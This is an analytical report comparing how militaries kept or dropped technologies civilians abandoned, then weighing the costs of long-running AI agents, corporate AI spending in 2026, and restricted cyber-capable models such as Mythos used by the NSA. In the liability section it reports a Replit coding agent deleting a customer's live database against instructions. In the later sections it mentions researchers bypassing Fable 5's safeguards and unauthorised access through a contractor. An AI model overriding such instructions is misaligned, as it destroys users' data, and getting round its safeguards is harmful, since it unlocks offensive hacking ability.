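Concorde only partly fits the pattern of militaries keeping a capability that civilian markets drop. The British and French airliner carried about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound and last flew commercially in 2003. Fuel and maintenance were expensive, bans on supersonic flight over land limited its routes, and a fatal crash in 2000 damaged public confidence. Air forces still fly supersonic jets, but they had them long before Concorde, mostly for short bursts of speed in combat. No air force took over carrying a hundred people across an ocean at that speed, so if the capability is defined by that work, everyone gave it up.

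Nuclear-powered ships fit the claim better, but there was hardly a civilian market to abandon, because governments built the best-known nuclear cargo ships largely as demonstrations. These were the American *Savannah*, the West German *Otto Hahn* and the Japanese *Mutsu*. *Savannah* could not compete with oil-fired ships and left service in the early 1970s. *Otto Hahn* ran on nuclear power for about ten years before the Germans replaced its reactor with diesel engines. *Mutsu* leaked radiation during its first reactor test at sea, in 1974, and never carried commercial cargo.

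Navies have kept their reactors for more than half a century since then. A diesel submarine has to come up regularly because its engines need air, while a nuclear one can stay submerged for months. That advantage is of no use to a cargo ship. The US Navy sent its first nuclear submarine to sea in 1955, before any of these nuclear cargo ships existed, and would have paid for the advantage however those ships had fared. Russia still runs nuclear icebreakers as a civilian state fleet.

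### The Army's augmented-reality headset

Microsoft's HoloLens was a headset that overlaid computer images on the wearer's view of the world. Microsoft sold it mainly to businesses and stopped making it in 2024. The US Army had signed the first contract for a military version, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), in November 2018. This version was to include night vision, navigation and help with aiming. An award in March 2021 set a spending ceiling of $21.9 billion, according to MeriTalk's *DoD OIG Scorches AR Headset Purchase Process, Warns $22B Could Be Wasted*.

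In April 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general warned that the Army could waste all the money it planned to spend on 121,500 headsets, because soldiers might not want to use them. The inspector general's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that officials had surveyed soldiers after each round of tests and used the answers to improve the design. But they had never set a minimum level of soldier acceptance, so no survey result could count as a failure. The Army's head of acquisition replied that existing regulations already covered the matter, and the inspector general left its recommendations open.

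The Army bought 5,000 headsets in 2022 and 5,000 of an improved version in 2023. Soldiers reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026). In February 2025 Microsoft asked to transfer the contract to Anduril, a defence technology company. The Army agreed in April and cancelled a test planned for that month. It does not intend to test, produce or field any version of the headset, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E).

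GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts the cost of the Army's IVAS headset programme, including development, at $1.8 billion, or about $180,000 for each headset produced. Nearly all the headsets are going into storage. Soldiers had found them hard to wear and no better than the equipment they already had, according to GAO findings quoted in Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026). According to Task & Purpose, an assistant inspector general told a House hearing that the Army's fast-moving requirements had led it to adopt "immature technologies", which then needed costly redesign.

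None of the 10,000 headsets will go to soldiers in the field, but the Army is still pursuing augmented reality after Microsoft left the business. It has awarded $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to a start-up called Rivet for prototypes of a replacement. Spending alone would therefore overstate how much the military uses the technology, and the same could be true of military AI agents.

### Expert systems and a walking robot

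In the 1980s the most commercially promising kind of AI was the expert system, a program that applied rules taken from human specialists to tasks such as diagnosis or scheduling. The US military funded much of this work. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on AI, chips, supercomputers and prototypes such as a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. The US started the initiative partly because it feared falling behind Japan, which had just announced its own programme to build intelligent computers.

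The commercial market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, and DARPA cut back as well. *The Second AI Winter*, a secondary history by KubeDojo, puts DARPA's funding for them at $3.6 million in 1986, $5.2 million in 1988 and $3 million in 1989–1990. These were small sums for the Pentagon, so it could easily have kept paying.

DARPA doesn't seem to have simply followed the market. By the same account, its internal reviewers had turned sceptical in 1987, the year before layoffs at Symbolics, which made specialised computers for AI. Companies and DARPA had both been held up by the slow work of turning experts' knowledge into rules. DARPA moved money towards parallel computers, which many of its managers found more promising. The National Research Council knew of no objective assessment of the whole programme and no breakdown of its spending by field.

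The fullest history is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), which DARPA commissioned. Gwern's review of the book, *ARPA and SCI*, concludes that the results were mixed and that many of the goals came too early for the technology of the time. Another review, *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the book concentrates more on individual managers than on institutions or policies. The book is therefore a better guide to how DARPA chose its projects than to why the armed services did not step in when DARPA pulled back.

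This case counts against the argument that rivalry makes militaries keep technologies that civilian markets drop. The United States had a named competitor and a large, inexpensive programme, but it still cut the funding once its own reviewers doubted that the systems would work.

The military was the first to give up on walking robots. With money from DARPA and the US Marine Corps, Boston Dynamics developed the LS3, a four-legged robot meant to carry 400 pounds of equipment for a foot squad. The Marines turned it down in 2015, mainly because its engine was loud enough to give away their position. The company later built Spot, a smaller, quieter electric robot, and put it on general sale in 2020 to businesses, which use it for jobs such as inspecting industrial sites. The previous section's model predicts that a military will drop a machine before companies do in cases like this, where noise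 that would only annoy factory workers could get Marines killed.

### Military research after a market crash

Nextgov's *The AI bubble in Defense*, a November 2025 analysis, suggests that if investment in AI collapsed, defence organisations in the United States and elsewhere might take over basic AI research and capture the value that private investors left behind. The precedent is AI's early history, when US defence agencies paid for much of the founding research, including the Perceptron, an early neural network that grew out of military work on recognising targets.

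The article acknowledges that the US government has the money but may lack the will, since its support for basic science has been weakening. China, India or the Gulf states might step in instead. It adds that the techniques behind the next advance often look unpromising during a downturn, and that the US government may prefer to fund whatever companies are already doing.

The record of the 1980s makes the prediction look even weaker. In AI's early decades, the military was creating a field that had no industry. Expert systems are a closer parallel because they had a commercial market that failed, and in that case DARPA reduced its spending. Strategic Computing was also much smaller in scale, costing around $100 million a year across all its fields, about a hundredth of the previous section's illustrative figure for developing frontier AI. A defence agency could pay for research groups at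 that price and keep useful ideas alive, but that is not the same as having a working frontier agent.

After earlier downturns, businesses stopped calling their products AI and sold them as "rule-based automation" or "software agents". The article also predicts that defence contractors might do the same with labels such as "data analytics". A search of contract titles after a crash could then suggest that companies and armed forces had abandoned AI when they had only stopped using the term.

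### What the retained technologies had in common

Four conditions seem likely to encourage militaries to keep a technology that civilian markets drop: nothing else does its task well, its design already works, its cost is affordable and a military buyer is committed to it. The table leaves out Concorde, whose job no military took over.

| Technology | Substitute for the military's task | Working design | Cost to the military | Committed buyer | Result |
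|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iridium | None with global coverage | Yes | $36 million a year | Yes | Kept, and civilian sales resumed |
| Vector supercomputers | No American one for codebreaking | Yes, with risky upgrades | $10–15 million a year for development, plus purchases | Yes, with unsteady funding | Kept for about ten years |
| Naval reactors | None for months underwater | Yes | Very high | Yes | Kept |
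| IVAS headset | Existing equipment | No | $1.8 billion in total | Yes, until 2025 | Dropped, with a new attempt under way |
| Expert systems | Human specialists | Only for narrow tasks | Up to $5.2 million a year from DARPA | No | Cut back |
| LS3 robot | Vehicles and soldiers | No, too loud | Prototypes only | No | Dropped |

Militaries tended to keep technologies that had no substitute and whose designs worked. Cost explains much less, since navies kept the most expensive technology in the table and DARPA cut one of the cheapest. A committed buyer wasn't enough either, as the Army was prepared to spend up to $21.9 billion on IVAS. This explanation relies partly on hindsight, because a technology that a military has kept for decades will naturally look irreplaceable. The codebreaking case is less open to that objection, since the Defense Science Board identified the need before anyone knew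 whether the new machine would succeed.

By these two tests, most long-horizon agents look more like expert systems than like nuclear submarines. Skilled staff can usually do the same work, though more slowly, and developers replace their models so often that no design stays settled for long. Network defence may be an exception if attacks become too fast or too numerous for human analysts. If the supercomputer case is a guide, a cyber command or an intelligence agency might then keep agents for one task that nothing else could do, while most of the armed forces stopped using them along with civilian users.

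### Limits of hand-picked cases

These cases show that retention can succeed or fail, but not how often. They are well known partly because they make good stories, and no complete list exists of the technologies that civilian buyers have abandoned. Prototypes that an army quietly dropped leave little trace, and secret programmes that an intelligence agency still runs may leave none. Missing the dropped prototypes makes retention look more common than it is, missing the secret programmes makes it look rarer, and nobody can say which effect is larger.

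Six cases also can't establish which conditions matter. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in sixteen ways, so most combinations have no example. The same cases would fit other explanations, such as that militaries keep whatever they have already built into their operations. Nearly all the detailed records are American. Japan and Russia provide only a hint that a civilian arm of government may keep what the market drops.

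### Copying and obsolescence

Hardware wears out. Cray's T90 computers broke down so often that servicing them cost more than customers paid for the service, and the company expected almost all of them to be out of use by the end of 2003. A trained AI model is a set of files, and a copy works as well as the original, so a military with its own copy could keep the model much more easily than a satellite network. A military that reached the model only through the developer's servers would depend on the developer to keep them running, as Iridium's customers depended on Motorola in 2000, when it was ready to bring the satellites down.

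The ease of copying software helps civilian buyers too. When new owners took over Cray in 2000, they put a discontinued machine, the T3E, back on sale within three months because the design and the engineers were still there. A developer that had kept its old models could bring back a withdrawn agent even faster, without a factory or spare parts. A gap between military and civilian use should therefore be shorter for software than for hardware, unless the developer withdrew the agent because it was dangerous.

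Obsolescence is the greater problem for a military that wants to keep an old model. GAO contrasts commercial technology cycles "measured in months" with the twelve years or more that major US weapon programmes now take to deliver a first capability. An old satellite phone still connects calls whatever its rivals can do, but the usefulness of the network-defence agent in the previous section depends on what its rivals can do. Keeping the agent useful takes people as well as files. The National Research Council described supercomputing as an ecosystem of hardware, software and skilled specialists, all of which have to stay strong for any of it to work. A military that copied a model's files could still have nobody who knew how to repair it two years later.

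## What long-running AI agents cost companies, and whether companies are giving them up

Companies will drop long-horizon agents over price only if the agents cost more than the people who would otherwise do the work. METR's time horizons don't show whether they do, because METR tries to measure the most a model can do and gives it plenty of computing power. Attempts to estimate costs from METR's data have produced opposite answers.

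### Ord's hourly cost

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed measuring an agent's cost per hour of human work. He divides the cost of a task at the model's time horizon by the time a skilled person needs for it. If running an agent costs $60 on a task that takes an engineer two hours, its hourly cost is $30, however fast the agent works. If time horizons and total costs both triple every year, this rate stays the same. If costs grow faster than time horizons, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable. Ord compares that outcome to Formula 1, which shows what is possible rather than practical.

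Ord worked from a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against spending. He couldn't use METR's total spending on each model, because METR runs a model at least until more computing stops improving its results, and often far longer. On the chart, the line for human engineers is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. The curves for AI models climb and then flatten.

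Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so any fixed hourly rate is a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper rates lie further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the line that just touches its curve. He calls the point where they touch the sweet spot, and the model's hourly cost is lowest there. Beyond it, doubling the task length more than doubles the cost. The saturation point comes later, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. Ord admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

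The human engineer on the chart costs $120 an hour. At the task lengths where they are cheapest per hour, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 cost 40 cents an hour, and OpenAI's o3 costs $40. Hourly costs rise quickly on longer tasks. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much. On tasks of an hour and a half, the longest that o3 can complete half the time, it costs $350 an hour. Each attempt would cost $525, while an engineer would do the task for $180.

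Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concluded that practical use of agents will fall increasingly behind METR's trend. He cautioned that the chart covers few models and has no fitted trend lines, and that some curves jump at the end because the models gave no answer until the last moment. METR had also estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from those of an older one, o1, and Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower.

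Even if Ord is right, companies would only delay adopting an expensive new capability, and a military that paid the high price in the meantime would be an early buyer.

### The reply from METR's run data

A published reply to Ord used METR's records of individual runs instead of the chart. For each run, it multiplied the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes) by market prices, then divided the result by what a person would have cost for the same task. For tasks close to each model's time horizon, successful runs cost roughly 3% of the human price. That ratio had not risen as models improved from handling tasks of minutes to tasks of hours.

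Ord's critic then tested how fast models would progress under a tight budget. The critic fitted one curve for the chance that a model completes a task of a given length and another for the chance that a completed task costs less than a set fraction of the human price, then multiplied the two to get the chance that the model succeeds within budget. The length of the longest task for which this chance was at least 50% still doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, with spending caps from 1/4 to 1/32 of the human cost. That rate may slightly overstate progress, because the reply covers a period when models were passing through task lengths below 30 minutes, where Fithian found progress easier. The 3% figure doesn't depend on the doubling rate.

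The two analyses disagree mainly because Ord's chart shows the spending limit per task rather than the amount spent, and METR counted any run that had not finished within the limit as a failure. A model reaches a time horizon of an hour and a half partly by passing some much longer tasks, so the limit has to cover those tasks, but Ord divides it by the shorter time horizon. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but the limit had to exceed $10 before its time horizon reached that range. According to the reply, Ord's method overstates hourly costs by between 9 and 64 times, depending on the model, and errors that vary this much could create a rising trend where there is none.

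### Who is closer to the truth

The critic's reading of Ord's numbers is more convincing. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, makes the related point that a growing bill is no problem if the agent is doing work that would also have cost more to give to a person. It becomes a problem when the agent's cost rises as a fraction of the human cost, because if that continues, people will soon be cheaper. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 involved the first kind of cost increase, though it illustrates this with invented data.

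But 3% understates what a company would pay, because it covers only the computing for successful runs. At the time horizon, half of all attempts fail. If failures cost as much as successes, each success costs 6% of the human price, and if failures cost ten times as much, it costs 33%. Counting failures made a clear difference for o1 and o3 but little for most other models. The human price may also be too high, since METR thinks its contractors probably took longer than experts who already knew the project would have. If such an expert needed a third of the time, 3% would become 9%.

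None of these corrections makes the agent more expensive than a person, but checking its work might. If an engineer needs a fifth of the task's normal time to check each attempt, then at two attempts per success, checking adds 40% of what a person would cost to do the task. That is several times the cost of the computing. METR's tasks avoid this expense because software can score them automatically, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Some failures also cause damage that the inference bill leaves out, which is the loss L in the earlier model of when to run an agent.

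Ord also argued that reinforcement learning, a method of training models by trial and error, helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, according to *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Developers pay for training once, but longer outputs add to the cost of every use, so the burden would persist. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. Both sides could be right about different models. METR (2026), in a note on measuring agents' abilities, quotes research finding that a fixed capability gets dramatically cheaper while performance at the frontier keeps getting more expensive. A company that can wait a year would then see falling prices, and only a customer that always needs the newest model would face rising costs.

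### Prices for long tasks in mid-2026

The models in this dispute are now old. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested newer ones in June and July on long AI research tasks, such as writing fast code for graphics chips, and estimated the inference cost from public prices. Each model had three attempts at each task, and its score is the best of the three.

| Model | Best-of-three score | Mean inference cost per task |
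|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.790 | $89.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.772 | $16.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.757 | $33.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Lower | $4.30 |
| LongCat-2.0 | Lower | $3.90 |

On Ord's chart, even the most expensive model costs no more than paying the engineer for 45 minutes. The difference in cost between models matters more to a buyer. Opus 4.7 scores 0.018 higher than GPT-5.5 but costs more than five times as much, so a company could cut its bill by about 80% by switching from Opus 4.7 to GPT-5.5 and lose very little performance.

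The best evidence for Ord's side comes from work with no natural end. METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contestants and estimated that speeding up training by another 1% takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. It then ran six models as agents and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days.

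The better agents found some improvements early and then slowed down. METR uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget at which people become better value than an agent. It was $3,300 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, while two older models made no real progress. By the end, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have made it about 4% faster. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 came from changes good enough to adopt.

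These dollar figures are uncertain. The expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if people could gain 1% for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. METR's setup also wasted money, since each agent had constant use of 32 expensive chips and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a more efficient setup to cost less but not get much further. Newer models might get further. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% in late July on a reasoning benchmark tracked by the ARC Prize team, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8, and suggests that the same ability could help in the speedrun.

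A sensible company would spend the first few hundred or few thousand dollars of such a project on an agent and then hand the work to people. It should switch before the expenditure horizon, as soon as another dollar buys more progress from a person than from the agent. An armed force that cannot hire those people, or cannot clear them for secret work in time, would have a reason to keep the agent running. It would be retaining a capability only in the narrow sense of running the same agent for longer than a company would.

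### What buyers did in 2026

In the spring of 2026, some technology companies treated heavy use of AI as a sign of a good employee, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 a year was not using $250,000 worth of tokens. Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded usage. ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026) reported in July that the practice was ending as companies received the bills.

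Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told the Associated Press that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. She gave the example of a company with 20,000 developers spending $200 a month on each, a total of $4 million a month that no manager had planned for. If costs doubled every two months for a year, the $200 would become $12,800, so companies had to respond even if every token was useful.

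Wang described companies that used Claude Opus, then one of the most capable models, for everything, including writing emails. A technology chief told Axios that employees were asking AI models about the weather. In Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America*, a consultant described a client that spent half a billion dollars in one month because it had set no limits on its employees' Claude licences. The article also reported that Uber's chief operating officer found AI costs "harder to justify", and that Microsoft had cancelled most of its licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, partly because of cost.

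The Microsoft case is the closest to withdrawal, but Microsoft sells a competing coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, so moving its programmers from a rival's agent to its own is a change of supplier. Uber's complaint is about value for money, which a company can address by spending more carefully.

McKinsey's *Burning through the AI budget* reports that 93% of survey respondents had exceeded their AI budgets and that 62% of organisations had moved beyond experiments to active deployment. Companies that exceed their budgets have used more AI than they planned or paid more for it, and neither is a sign that they are giving it up. McKinsey thinks that businesses could cut these costs by 20–30% with better management. At the growth rate Wang described, growth would cancel out that saving within a month or so.

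Companies have also been looking for "model routing" tools, which send easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to expensive models. Test results suggest that this can save a lot of money. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran agents three times on everyday tasks that took them a few minutes at most. The cost per task that a model solved all three times was $2.69 for GPT-5.4, $0.58 for GLM 5 Turbo and $0.31 for Gemini 3 Flash. GLM 5 Turbo reliably solved 95% as many tasks as GPT-5.4. If a company switched from GPT-5.4 to GLM 5 Turbo, OpenAI would lose a customer, but the company would still be using agents for nearly the same work.

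The executives quoted on this subject often have something to sell. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software, told CNBC that American businesses were privately "livid" about paying for tokens that created no value. Ali Ansari, who runs a model-training firm, claimed that AI "only works for coding". That would matter more if true, because companies outside software might then be dropping agents altogether. But Ansari offers no figures, and companies that found agents useless for legal or sales work would not be giving up a capability, because the agents had never been able to do those tasks.

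Some companies seem willing to cut staff before they give up agents. Anuj Kapur, who runs the software company CloudBees, told Axios that layoffs may be the only way some firms can offset their AI bills.

The developers' revenue is a poor measure of whether companies are giving up long-running agents. ABC News noted that tokenmaxxing boosted sales at Anthropic and OpenAI, so part of their income came from work that nobody needed. Revenue could slow because customers stop wasting tokens or prices fall, even if no useful task goes back to people. It could also keep growing while companies stop using agents for a few kinds of long task. Usage figures broken down by task length would be a much better measure.

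### Liability and insurance

A company that uses an agent may also have to pay for harm the agent causes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was less than a thousand dollars, but an agent that can move money or delete files could do far more harm than a chatbot.

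Some insurers have begun to limit their cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drew up a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for several kinds of management and professional liability policy. But Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began offering AI liability cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025.

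An insurance exclusion leaves a company free to use an agent but makes the company bear the loss, which matters more for small companies. Suppose an agent saves $500 on each task and has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $20 million of damage. The expected damage is $200 a task, so using the agent saves money on average. A large bank can absorb a $20 million loss, but a firm worth $5 million would go bankrupt, so it needs insurance. Exclusions would therefore make small firms stop using the agent first, and the capability would remain in civilian use at large ones.

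Well-known failures have not usually ended in withdrawal either. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer told it to change nothing. Replit apologised, separated test databases from live ones and kept selling the agent. This is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to behave. One case can't show that this response is typical, and companies that quietly stop using an agent after an accident have little reason to announce it.

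### Rationing or withdrawal

Companies in 2026 were mostly rationing AI. They stopped rewarding heavy use, questioned their bills and looked for ways to send easy work to cheaper models. By the test in the first section, a company that moves the same work to a cheaper agent hasn't withdrawn. There is no clear sign that companies have stopped using agents for programming, where the evidence that agents are useful is strongest, and the figures for computing costs give companies little reason to stop.

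Rationing could still end long tasks in particular. A monthly allowance of $200 per developer would pay for thousands of short questions, but for only two of the research tasks that Opus 4.7 did at $89.90 each. The developer could instead run 12 of them on GPT-5.5 or 46 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Under a strict limit, companies would probably give up long runs on the most expensive models and open-ended research like the NanoGPT work, where the agent's progress slows after a few thousand dollars. If any companies are already giving up long-running agents over price, they are probably cutting these uses, but none of the published surveys separates such runs from ordinary chatbot use.

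The reports about buyers come almost entirely from American companies. Firms elsewhere pay similar prices for American models but often pay lower wages, so an agent may save them less in Poland or India than it would in California. If computing costs 3% as much as an American engineer, though, it would still cost only 12% as much as an engineer who earns a quarter of the American wage. The cheapest models in the table are Chinese, and companies willing to use them have even less reason to give up agents because of the computing bill.

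## Models withheld from the public but used by security agencies

Computing costs gave companies little reason to give up AI agents in 2026, but developers refused to sell some capabilities openly at any price. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept off the open market that April because of its hacking ability. The NSA used the model, but so did banks and software companies, so the case only partly fits the claim that militaries keep capabilities that civilian markets give up.

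### From Project Glasswing to the NSA

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to the model so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists ten companies as partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software received access. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the model on vulnerable networks and found that it could do work that takes professionals days, so the capability Anthropic withheld was long-horizon, agentic hacking.

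Later that month Axios' *Scoop* reported that the NSA was among the organisations Anthropic had not named. One source said that other parts of the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, were also using the model. The NSA was using it even though the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over usage restrictions, and the Pentagon's leaders wanted their contractors to drop the company. A court upheld the label in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

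The NSA's use of the model is less certain, because most of the details come from one Financial Times report based on anonymous sources. According to *Financial Times* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of that report, about six Anthropic engineers were inside the agency in early June, helping it apply Mythos to intelligence work. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) reports that the NSA first ran the model on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and had begun to explore offensive uses. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the NSA used Mythos in a live operation.

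Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reported that the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had Mythos Preview but CISA did not yet have it. CISA is the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, so it had at least as good a defensive use for the model as the NSA.

### Mostly private users

Outside government, most known users of this restricted capability were civilian. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. The original partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Security agencies seldom announce what software they use, so their share of the unnamed users may be larger than it appears.

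This case fits the four-part test badly for the same reason. Anthropic had never sold Mythos Preview to the public, so nobody outside the programme had access to give up. The companies with the most obvious use for the model received it when the NSA did or earlier, since many partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement.

### The size of the jump

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview, whose release was restricted, scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had no such restriction, was about three months ahead.

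The index mostly measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for that much searching. In curl, a heavily audited open-source tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

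Exclusive early access was probably worth more to the NSA's offensive side than to a bank, if the agency used the model to enter foreign networks. Entering a network requires a working attack. A company that repairs its own software mainly needs to find flaws, although a working attack helps confirm which ones are real.

Epoch AI's estimate also gives a rough idea of how long the advantage should last. If progress had stayed on trend, a typical frontier model would have matched Mythos Preview by about November 2026, with a wider interval of July 2026 to May 2027. In June, Anthropic similarly expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months.

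### How long the public waited

The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that it had the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but redirected risky requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic's tests showed that several weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with stricter safeguards, which also block harmless programming requests more often.

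| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Weeks after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations | 0 |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations | 8 |
| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5 with safeguards | 9 |
| 1 July | The public again, after the shutdown | 12 |
| 21 August | Business customers, for scans of their own code | 19 |
| 6 October | Security teams that pass Anthropic's vetting | 26 |

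For most kinds of work, the public waited nine weeks, or 12 if the three days in June don't count. The first partners' head start was a few weeks longer because they used the model before the announcement. Later versions had no planned delay, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day and announced the 5.2 versions of both together in November.

Eight months after the announcement, the public still cannot freely use the hacking ability. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* states that most applications still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can complete a simulated operation from start to finish, Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5.2 76.3%. Anthropic published the last score months after the others, and the tasks may have changed in between, but the gap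 in capability between vetted users and everyone else has probably widened. Outside the restricted fields, the safeguards reduce performance very little. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a benchmark of scientific research, against 75.3% for Mythos 5.2.

### Who may use Mythos now

Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists can use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and they don't have to work for a government. The model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the same as Fable 5.2 and 68% less than Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, so price doesn't keep civilians out.

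Other companies can get some of the benefit without direct access. Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos to scan their own code for flaws and suggest repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They see the findings but cannot give the model other instructions, so they get its defensive capabilities but not its offensive ones.

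The restriction now depends on safeguards rather than on withholding a special model. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench with its safeguards off, more than the restricted Mythos 5.1. The public already has a model with most of the ability, but the safeguards block its use. Anthropic could make that ability available in a day by removing them, and so could anyone who found a general way around them.

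Restrictions on access can also fail. *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, records that unauthorised users reached Mythos through a third-party contractor. The summary does not cover what they did with it. Access is hard to limit to the some 200 organisations on the list because each has its own contractors.

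### OpenAI's restricted models and British access

OpenAI has made much the same arrangement. It places fewer restrictions on its cyber models for vetted security researchers, companies and government partners than for ordinary customers. While the White House was still negotiating over Mythos Preview in the spring, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to federal, state and foreign governments. Private firms also had access to its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks was using it alongside Mythos. About 30% of the flaws the models reported in the company's products were false alarms, though the rate fell once the company had taught them about the software they were searching.

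GPT-5.6 was a more troubling case because the government asked OpenAI to hold it back. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners. On the same day, the government cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. A developer has a commercial reason to widen access as soon as it thinks that is safe, but a government that wants an intelligence advantage has a reason to delay it further.

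British intelligence has said it gets access to Mythos Preview through the AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry. The institute publishes its test results, so the public also learned from the institute what the model could do. The NSA has published nothing comparable about its own use.

Foreign governments are also in a weaker position than American companies. The June order applied to every foreign national, and after the partial release on 26 June, more than 100 American institutions had Mythos 5 while allied officials were still waiting for access. For those few days, access depended more on nationality than on whether the user was military, and an American bank could have had a more capable cyber model than a European army.

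### Models made only for governments

Some models have versions that civilians cannot buy, such as Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic announced in June 2025 for US agencies that work with classified information. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less often when given documents with secret markings, which a public model may decline to handle. Few companies outside defence need this, so Claude Gov is better described as a product for one kind of customer than as a capability that the market gave up. Fewer refusals would matter more if they extended to work that the developer forbids its other customers to do, such as attacking other people's networks.

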